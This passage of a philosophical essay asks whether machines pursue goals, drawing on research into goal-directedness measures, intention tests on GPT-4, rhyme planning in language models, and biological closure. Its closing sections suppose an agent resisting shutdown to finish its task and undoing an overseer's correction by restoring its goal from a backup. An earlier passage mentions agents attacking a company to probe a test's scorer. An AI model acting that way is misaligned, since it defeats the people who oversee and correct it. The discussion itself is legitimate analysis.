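The definition is useful for assessing recommendation systems, which may push people towards extreme opinions because people with extreme opinions click more predictably. Some researchers had suggested rewarding a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of actual clicks. But if engineers build this model from records of past clicks, the system still influences opinions in a goal-directed way by the definition's standard. If recommendations affected people's opinions differently, the records would be different, and so would the predicted clicks and the system's policy.

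### How much does a goal help us to predict?

A system can also pursue a goal more or less consistently. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures this by how much better we can predict a system's behaviour if we assume that it pursues a certain goal, more or less competently, than if we assume that it chooses at random. The measure is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict its behaviour.

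Suppose there is no ice, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can see it. It goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. We can calculate its goal-directedness in five steps:

1. We consider every prediction of the form "the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability r". If r is 0.5, the mouse is choosing at random, and if r is 1, it always gets the cheese.
2. The best of these predictions for this mouse is r = 0.9.
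3. We score a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. For r = 0.9 this is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47.
4. The score for random choice is log₂ 0.5 = −1.
5. The difference between the two scores is 0.53, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.53 bits.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
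| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |

The mouse in the last row usually avoids the cheese. It scores as high as the mouse that usually finds the cheese, because avoiding it that often is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

In this example, the mouse's behaviour also carries 0.53 bits of information about the cheese's location, in the sense that Juarrero took from information theory. But the two measures can differ. If the cheese is always on the right, and the mouse always turns right out of habit, its behaviour carries no information about where the cheese is, yet it scores a full bit for pursuing cheese. Moving the cheese would reveal the habit. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure only describes behaviour under the conditions in which we observe it, and suggest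 that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might separate true goals from spurious ones.

This has happened with real programs. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, describe experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. One program learned to play well, but when researchers moved the coin, it ignored the coin and still ran to the end. Another program, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin. As long as the coin was at the end, nobody could have told from the programs' success which one was pursuing the coin.

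The score also depends on which goal we test for. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for pursuing its own movements, so MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how far a language model pursues the text it produces would tell us little. If we don't test for the goal a system actually pursues, its score may be misleadingly low. The measure therefore doesn't settle Richard Taylor's question of whether the thermostat's goal concerns the room or the metal strip, since both goals predict its behaviour equally well until somebody holds a candle under the strip.

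In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues gave a simulated agent a goal of one to four squares in a small grid with a cliff and a gusty wind. As they added squares, the best policy for reaching the goal scored lower. This makes sense if we treat the score as evidence, because more squares make the goal easier to reach, and doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at anything. But the score doesn't show what inside the system produces the behaviour. Two mice that behave alike get the same score, even if one remembers where the cheese is and the other finds it by smell.

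### What if the outcome were certain anyway?

Ward and colleagues try to define the intention with which an agent acts. In their simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for her, provided that it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Suppose Anna opens the window, which freshens the air and makes the room cold. If the air were going to be fresh anyway, she would be just as happy to leave the window shut, so she intends to freshen the air. She would still want to open the window if the room were going to be cold anyway, so she doesn't intend to make it cold.

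This needs refinement, because people often have several reasons for an action. Ward and colleagues give the example of a woman who donates to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax, when none of these reasons would have been enough by itself. They therefore look for the smallest *set* of outcomes such that, if all of them were guaranteed, another action would be just as good. This set contains her three reasons, but not the newsletter that the charity starts sending her.

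The definition relies on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues apply it to the nephew who accidentally runs over his uncle while on his way to kill him. The nephew doesn't know the pedestrian is his uncle, so as far as he knows, running him over doesn't further his plan. They conclude that he did not intend to cause the death.

The climber is a harder case, because he knows exactly whom he is holding. If he had known from the start that the other man was about to step onto a ledge, he would have had no reason to think of dropping him, the thought would not have unnerved him, and his hand would have stayed closed. So guaranteeing that he would be rid of the weight anyway changes what his hand does, and the definition seems to imply that he dropped the man intentionally. Ward and colleagues could reply that their definition applies only to decisions, and that he never decided to open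 his hand. That is true, but then the definition assumes the difference between acting and merely moving, which causalists had hoped to explain.

For machines, whose beliefs are hard to examine, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. We guarantee an outcome and see whether the system then behaves differently. They tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023:

| What the researchers guaranteed | What GPT-4 did differently | What the test implies |
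|---|---|---|
| An ambulance is on its way to a user who may be having a heart attack | It recommended aspirin, after first telling the user only to call for help | It intended the user to get medical help |
| The user says "banana", after instructions to make him say it | It stopped hinting at bananas | It intended him to say "banana" |
| The user says "apple", after the same instructions | Nothing: it still hinted at bananas | It did not intend him to say "apple" |
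| The user already knows how to make an explosive | It refused to translate a recipe that it had translated before | It intended him to learn how to make the explosive |

The last result is absurd, or at least suspicious. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the recipe was for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made harmlessness count for more than helpfulness. In either case, the intervention did more than guarantee the outcome. Anna's neighbour has the same difficulty when he tries to change only her intention.

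Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, explains that people usually mean much more by "intention". An intention stores the result of deliberation and commits a person to it, so that she and others can plan around it. If she finds a road blocked, we expect her to look for another route. Experiments by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe found that people also consider skill an important part of acting intentionally. Suppose a beginner at darts tries to hit the bullseye with every throw, succeeds once, and then misses widely. On Ward and colleagues' definition, he intentionally caused the hit, but people may call it beginner's luck.

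### When several agents act as one

The definition of an agent does not require a system to be any particular size. Many learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues count these as two agents. The critic's goal is to make accurate predictions, and the actor's is to choose the actions that the critic rates highest. Neither has the goal of getting the reward, although the whole program behaves as if it had that goal.

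Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, explain this by comparing causal models at two scales. The simpler model is a valid summary of the detailed one if corresponding changes to each give the same result. They prove that a model with a single reward-seeking agent is a valid summary of the actor and critic.

They also simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their own country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new level of pollution by treating each country as one agent with its own preferences. They compared their errors with those of someone who simply predicted that nothing would change:

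| How the country decides | Change in the size of the errors |
|---|---|
| A scheme that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others | 95.0% smaller |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% smaller |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 9.3% larger |

So the first two kinds of country behaved very much like single agents. But the citizens' votes still produced every result, just as Hal's cells and nerves produce all his movements when he plays tennis. The simulation shows that it can be useful to say a whole has a goal, but it gives no reason to think that the whole has an influence beyond that of its parts. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a whole cannot adapt like an agent unless at least one of the parts that make its decisions adapts to something.

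They do not claim that rational pursuit of a goal is all there is to agency. They also exclude goals from the causes and effects in their diagrams. Suppose one person wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. Satisfying the first more means satisfying the second less, for logical rather than causal reasons. Von Wright would have welcomed this argument. But it concerns the connection between a goal and the outcome that satisfies it, so it leaves open whether a goal can cause an action.

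### Planning a rhyme

These definitions treat machines as black boxes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for something like an intention inside one. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which, like other language models, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In their example, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it", and the model continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to rhyme with the first and also make sense. The researchers found evidence that the model had represented a word that rhymed with "grab it" before it began the second line, although they had guessed that it wrote without much forethought.

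The researchers got this evidence by intervening on the network. They identified patterns of activity, called features, that represented the planned word, then suppressed them and added the features of a different word. When they tried this at different positions, the line's ending changed only if they intervened at the line break, several tokens before the model wrote the final word. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) calls this test the sharpest evidence for planning.

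If the result is right, the experiment meets a demand that the experiments with fingers and babies could not, because the researchers found the supposed plan before the behaviour and changed it directly. They could also replace the planned word with another and see whether the line changed to fit it, which is close to what Bishop required of an intention.

Several groups tested other models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used simpler methods in *What's the Plan?* and report that they could change both the rhyme of a couplet and the answer to a question by steering the models' activity. The size of a model seems to matter. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) steered the rhyme and tested whether the words before it changed too, as they should if a model is writing towards a rhyme. They changed more than random variation in word choice would explain in models with 8 and 14 billion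 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes an attempt to predict the coming rhyme from the models' activity. The rhyme was much easier to predict from activity at the last word of the first line and at the line break than from later activity. This is consistent with a plan, but it doesn't show that the information affects the rhyme.

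The September 2026 study *Planning or Improvisation?* applied Anthropic's test to open models, whose parameters anyone can examine, and did not find a plan at the line break, where changes had no effect on the rhyme. When the researchers steered a model throughout the line, the added word appeared in 1,545 lines, as the first word in 1,540 of them, and never redirected the rhyme. The added word therefore acted like a push, affecting only what came next, whereas in the 2025 experiment it seemed to guide the whole line.

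These results don't refute the claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is a different model. *Planning or Improvisation?* also points out that the method finds features that help to write a rhyming word, so it would miss a plan that didn't show up in them. But one result on one company's model, with mixed results elsewhere, doesn't show that language models in general plan their rhymes.

### What would von Wright say is missing?

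Von Wright argued that we can't find out about an intention independently of the action it leads to. A planned word seems to be a counterexample if we regard it as a simple kind of intention. He could reply that researchers know a feature represents "rabbit" only because they have seen how it relates to text. But they can learn this from other texts, so they don't need to see how *this* line ends before they change the feature.

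His better reply is that a planned word is not an intention. The planned word explains why the line ended as it did, just as nerve events explain why Anna's arm rose. To understand the line as an attempt to rhyme, we have to know what a couplet is and what the user asked for. A person who writes a couplet can say why she wanted it to rhyme, defend her choice of word, and give up the rhyme for a better joke. None of the experiments tests whether the model has reasons in this sense.

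Von Wright thought that acting for reasons requires language and self-reflection, and he used this requirement to distinguish people from cats. Language models are harder to exclude than cats because they produce language, including what look like reasons for what they have done. He would want to know whether their stated reasons have anything to do with what they do. That is partly an empirical question, and interventions like those on the rhymes are a good way to study it.

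Investigators already explain machines' actions by citing motives. For example, the evaluation organisation METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face seemed primarily motivated by understanding how a test's scorer worked.

### Where is a deployed agent's goal?

Many companies now build agents by connecting a language model to tools and letting it work through a task in many steps. Suppose Anna tells such an agent to air the room before her guests arrive. The agent can open the window with a motor, and it keeps notes from earlier evenings. Its weights, which are most of the parameters adjusted in training, don't determine this goal by themselves, because the same weights would have worked equally well if Anna had asked it to keep the room warm.

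Changing either the weights or the instructions can change what a system pursues. The two CoinRun programs pursued different things because they had trained on different levels. GPT-4 tried to make a user say "banana" because it was prompted to, without being retrained to do so. So by Woodward's standard, both the weights and the prompt are causes of what the system does. In Dretske's terms, training is a structuring cause that connects instructions with behaviour, and Anna's instruction is a trigger. But her instruction also determines how the agent will respond to later events, so it is a structuring cause of those responses.

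MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about measurement. Suppose we tell a program to go left or right, each half of the time, and it always obeys. Its goal-directedness is zero if we measure only whether it pursues one fixed side, but one bit if we measure whether it pursues the side we named. They say we can fully appreciate the goal-directedness of such a system only if we count the instruction as part of its goal.

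This fits Juarrero's view that what a system aims at depends on its context as well as its parts. This dependence on context also affects how we apply the causal definition of an agent. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapted to changes described in its prompt, so a language model may be more of an agent than a thermostat is, even though engineers usually freeze its weights before they release it. If we told Anna's agent that someone had rewired the motor so that "open" now closes the window, it might adapt without any change to its weights. Whether it is an agent then depends on whether we count what it reads as part of the system or part of the world.

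Not everything that affects what the agent does is part of its goal. If the motor breaks, the agent can no longer open the window, but if it then asks Anna to open it, it still has the same goal. Similarly, a note that one guest is allergic to pollen may lead the agent to switch on an air filter instead, because it still aims at fresh air and has learned of a better way to get it. But a note reading "from now on, keep the room warm" could replace the goal, just as a new instruction from Anna could. We can tell the two kinds of note apart by the method that worked for the mouse, which is to change what the agent's actions lead to and see which outcome it continues to pursue.

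Other agents complicate this further. Suppose Anna's agent only carries out the suggestions of a second agent, which predicts how comfortable her guests will be. We might find that the pair aims at the guests' comfort although neither agent does so alone, as with the actor and the critic. We could then change the pair's goal by altering the second agent's predictions, without changing the first agent's weights or instructions.

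All this supports what Juarrero says about context, but not her claim that constraints cause in a special way. The weights, the prompt, the notes and the other agent's predictions exist before the action they influence, and we can change each one to see how the action changes. A causalist can therefore agree that the agent's goal isn't located in any one of them. He would say the same about the goal of Anna, who is airing the room partly because her guests asked her to.

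## Must a machine maintain itself to have goals of its own?

Most people would say airing the room is Anna's own goal, even if her guests suggested it. They would be less willing to say this of her agent, which is airing the room because Anna told it to. In both cases the goal came from somebody else, so its origin can't explain the difference. One explanation is that Anna's body keeps rebuilding itself, while a machine depends on people to build and repair it.

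Juarrero makes a similar distinction. She says that an electrical generator needs a governor that somebody imposes from outside, but a heart doesn't. The heart's cells steady one another, and each beats more regularly as part of the heart than it would alone. She describes systems like the heart as "virtual governors that give orders to themselves".

### Who sets the boundaries?

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that physics and chemistry don't fully explain how a machine works. The same laws hold for a working thermostat and a heap of its parts, but the working thermostat has different boundary conditions, an arrangement that the laws leave open and that a designer chose for a purpose. Polanyi thought living things also depend on boundary conditions that physics and chemistry don't determine. As Juarrero reads him, something outside a system always has to set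 these conditions, because "no level can gain control over its own boundary conditions".

Juarrero accepts this for machines but not for organisms. She cites Kant's example of a tree, which produces its leaves and depends on them to live. She finds something similar in autocatalytic reactions, such as the one in the mixture that changes colour.

Juarrero's line between machines and self-organising systems is hard to apply consistently. She classes tornadoes and Bénard cells with machines but counts hurricanes as goal-directed. If a hurricane can have a goal even though the warm sea and the atmosphere set its boundaries, then boundaries set by an engineer don't rule out goals either. To exclude machines, she needs a stricter test than self-organisation.

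### Closure in a simple cell

The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen proposed such a test. He used "efficient cause" in a sense close to Aristotle's. When an enzyme turns sugar into fat, the sugar is the material cause, and the enzyme is the efficient cause because it brings the change about. A system is closed to efficient causation if it makes and maintains everything that acts as an efficient cause within it. Despite the name, such a system still takes in food and reacts to its surroundings. Rosen held that a material system is an organism if and only if it is closed in this way. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) call this one of the most prominent proposals for a theoretical definition of life.

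Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, put a similar idea in terms of constraints. In outline, a set of constraints is closed if each of them meets three conditions:

1. It affects some process but stays the same for as long as that process takes.
2. Over a longer period it needs replacement or repair, and this happens through a process that another constraint in the set channels.
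3. It helps in turn to maintain at least one other constraint in the set.

*An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) notes that these constraints are close to Rosen's efficient causes, and gives enzymes and the blood vessels that direct oxygen around the body as examples. According to *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026), both accounts treat closure as a fixed point, meaning that the parts that do the producing are the same as the parts they produce.

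*Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition in the Evolving Universe?* (2024) illustrates closure with three constraints and the three processes that rebuild them. We can turn this into an imaginary cell, far simpler than any real one:

| Constraint | Process it channels | What the process makes |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Building blocks stay close together and join up | Assemblers |
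| Assembler | Amino acids link into a chain | Enzymes |
| Enzyme | Food turns into fat molecules | Membrane |

Suppose the cell has 1,000 enzymes, each of which takes a tenth of a second to make a fat molecule, and half of the enzymes break down every ten hours. The chance that an enzyme breaks down during any one reaction is about two in a million, so the enzyme is stable over the process it channels. But the cell loses about 69 enzymes an hour (1,000 × ln 2 / 10), and the assemblers have to make as many to replace them. If the assemblers stopped, only about 60 enzymes would be left after forty hours. The membrane would start to leak, and the building blocks for new assemblers would drift away.

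No molecule in this cell makes itself. The enzymes make fat, the fat forms a membrane, and later enzymes come from assemblers that formed inside that membrane. Closure is therefore compatible with the ordinary order of causes and effects. Rosen also claimed that no mechanism can contain a closed path of efficient causes, which has led to a long mathematical dispute. The claim looks wrong if a mechanism is a set of organised parts and activities, as the new mechanists say, because this cell is such a set and we can calculate what each part does.

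The test is meant to exclude things like a candle flame. The flame's heat melts wax, the wax climbs the wick and evaporates, and the burning vapour produces more heat. These processes sustain one another, but none of them makes a new wick. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) says that candles, tornadoes and Bénard cells close a loop of processes but not necessarily a loop of constraints. The philosopher Justin Garson objects that many simple systems nobody would call alive would still pass the test.

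### From closure to goals

This theory of life needs a further argument to become a theory of goals. Mossio and Bich (2017) supply one in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* In a closed system, a part exists partly because of what earlier parts like it did. Our cell has enzymes today because yesterday's enzymes kept its membrane intact, much as Larry Wright's formula requires.

Closure also provides a standard of success. An enzyme that stops working has failed, because the cell will fall apart if enough enzymes stop. A stuck thermostat fails only by the standard of someone who wanted a warm room. Mossio and Bich conclude that closure gives purposes, norms and functions a basis in nature, without a designer or an observer to assign them.

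López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, build a general theory of agency on this. They define a system as autonomous if it regenerates the constraints it needs to continue, and as goal-directed if it also tends towards states that keep it going. An agent must also anticipate relevant changes and adjust how it deals with its surroundings before they happen. They don't restrict the theory to carbon chemistry, and allow that a synthetic, non-living system could qualify.

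### Testing a thermostat and an agent

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose testing for closure by interrupting a constraint and seeing whether the system restores it, replaces it or works around it without relying on supplies from the experimenter or a host.

The metal strip in Anna's thermostat met the first condition for closure, since it directed the current for years without being used up. But nothing in the thermostat makes metal strips, so if we took the strip out, the heater wouldn't work properly until Anna had the thermostat repaired. López-Díaz and Gershenson add that somebody else also decided what a thermostat senses, what it controls and what counts as success.

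The agent that airs Anna's room is a more complicated case:

| What we remove | What it did | How it comes back |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Determined how the agent responds to text | The company that runs the agent loads another copy |
| The processor | Carried out the calculations | A technician installs a new one |
| Anna's instruction | Set the task | Anna repeats it |
| Notes from earlier evenings | Influenced how the agent does the task | The agent may write new ones |

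The notes come closest to passing. The agent produces them, and they direct its later behaviour while staying the same. But the processor and the weights don't depend on the notes, so the dependence doesn't form a closed loop. López-Díaz and Gershenson conclude the same about a language model by itself, which doesn't make or maintain its hardware, energy supply, training, sensors or effectors. In their provisional comparison of different systems, they rate it the same as a virus outside its host.

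They also suggest measuring something close to closure. We list the parts of a system that connect signals with responses, weight each by how much the system's viability depends on it, and calculate the share of the total weight that belongs to parts the system maintains itself. If Anna's agent maintained only its notes, and they had 5% of the weight, it would score 0.05, while a cell that maintained all such parts would score 1. The weights are hard to assign because it is unclear what viability means for an agent. A cell's viability is its continued existence, but an agent's might be staying switched on or being able to air rooms, and the notes matter more for airing rooms. We would have to decide what counts as the agent's success before we could measure whether it sets its own standard of success.

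The answer also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Kenton and colleagues counted a thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, and we could look for closure in a thermostat together with the people who make thermostats and use them to keep warm. That larger system may well maintain itself, but mostly because it contains people. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that a factory can build robots without being autonomous, and that a language model could become one component of an organisation that physically rebuilds what it needs. The agent would then be the whole organisation rather than the model alone.

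It is also unclear how much outside help a machine could receive and still have goals of its own. A hermit crab lives in a shell that a snail made and cannot make one itself, but nobody concludes that the crab's efforts to protect itself serve the snail's goals. Suppose an agent earned money, rented its own servers and paid technicians to repair them. It would depend on others for far more than the crab does, but this looks like a difference of degree. Mossio and Bich think closure outside biology is highly unlikely. They may be right about machines that rebuild themselves molecule by molecule, but this is less obvious for machines that get people to repair them.

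### Can goals come from training?

Training may also give a machine goals. A program trained by reinforcement learning acts as it does because of what such behaviour has led to, and this history is a structuring cause of what it does now. Mossio and Bich found the same pattern in the cell. If that pattern is enough for a cell to have a goal, it should be enough for a trained program, even if someone else supplies its electricity.

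López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that selection can work without closure. It requires that patterns vary, that some persist more than others, and that there is some way of reconstructing those that persist. They are discussing chemistry, but their description also fits the training of AI systems well. They deny that a pattern selected this way is an autonomous self, because nothing in it maintains the conditions for its own survival.

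A defender of closure might add that engineers choose what to reward, whereas nobody chose what natural selection would favour. But shepherds chose which dogs to breed, and a sheepdog's urge to herd still seems to be its own. The defender can reply that the dog, unlike the program, has a body that maintains itself. That is true, but herding does little to maintain that body beyond earning the dog food. Closure might explain why eating is the dog's own goal, but it doesn't explain why herding is.

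This difficulty applies to people too. For López-Díaz and Gershenson, the most basic goal of an autonomous system is to remain in existence. Anna's wish to make her guests comfortable does little for her survival, and a hunger striker's goal works against his, but nobody would say that his goal is therefore less his own than his appetite. They allow that some systems can revise their own norms while remaining the same organisation, which would cover the hunger striker. But then survival is no longer the standard, and we need some other reason to call the new goal his. Perhaps it fits the rest of what he cares about, or he would stand by it after reflection. Neither reason involves self-maintenance, so a machine might meet such a condition without closure. At most, closure would show that a system has some goals of its own, but not which ones.

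Juarrero's remarks on artificial neural networks also count against a strict requirement of closure. She says there is evidence that the organisation of a network's dynamics can embody "a robust sense of semantics", and she uses this to support her account of how intentions get their meaning. These networks don't build their own hardware. López-Díaz and Gershenson set a higher standard for meaning, semantic closure, which requires symbols to help construct the machinery that interprets them, as a cell's genes help to construct the molecules that read genes. Even if Juarrero is right, having meaning is not the same as having a goal. A network that recognises cats may represent them in some sense without pursuing any goal, so her remark removes one reason for denying that machines have goals but doesn't establish that they do.

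Finally, a system can pursue a goal persistently no matter who supplied it. If someone shuts a window that Anna's agent opened, the agent may reopen it, try another window or message her. A new employee who works hard at a project her manager chose is also pursuing a goal that someone else gave her. She could come to care about the project, or decide that it is pointless and resign. If calling the goal "her own" means that she could do these things, then whether a machine's goal is its own depends on what could lead the machine to keep or abandon it. Experiments could investigate that without settling whether the machine is alive.

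### Prediction, danger and correction

People who ask whether a machine has goals of its own often want to know something more practical, such as what it will do next, and closure hardly matters for that. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) describes an experiment in which physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed snake-like chains. When the physicists added a plastic bead, one chain took it up as a head and began to swim about, collecting loose spheres and moving faster as it grew. Observers found it hard not to say that it was hunting.

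The swimmer does not produce the magnetic field that drives it, and physicists can explain its motion with the ordinary laws of mechanics, electromagnetism and fluids. But someone who expects it to go on "hunting" will predict some of its behaviour correctly. Under Daniel Dennett's original definition, that is enough for it to count as an intentional system, whether or not it *really* has beliefs and desires. The measure of goal-directedness based on his view would also give a living mouse and a mechanical one the same value if they behaved in the same way.

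Danger doesn't require closure either. A homing torpedo can sink a ship although it will never repair itself, and viruses kill people by using cells they didn't build. A machine without closure can also have a reason to resist being switched off, even if its own survival is not among its goals. If Anna's agent has to air the room by nine, and she is about to switch it off at half past eight, staying on is a means to the goal she gave it. Whether it would resist depends on how well it can foresee the consequences of being switched off, and on what else it is trained or told to do.

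Closure would affect how long a dangerous machine could last without help. A machine that relies on people for power and repairs will stop once they all withdraw this support. That dependence is a limited safeguard, because a computer worm can survive for years on other people's machines without maintaining any of them.

Whether people can correct a system depends more directly on something like closure. Suppose a biologist destroys half of the 1,000 enzymes in our imaginary cell. If the assemblers go on making 69 an hour, there will be 750 enzymes after ten hours and 875 after twenty. To make a lasting change, she would have to alter the assemblers as well. But if engineers change the weights of Anna's agent, nothing in the agent normally changes them back.

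But an agent doesn't need full closure to undo a correction. Suppose it keeps its goal in a note that reads "keep the air fresh", and restores the note from a backup copy whenever the two differ. If Anna changes the note to "keep the room warm", the change will last only until the next check. The agent still depends on other people for its processor, power and weights, but it can regenerate the one part that Anna is trying to change. She would have to change the backup too, or stop the agent from using it.
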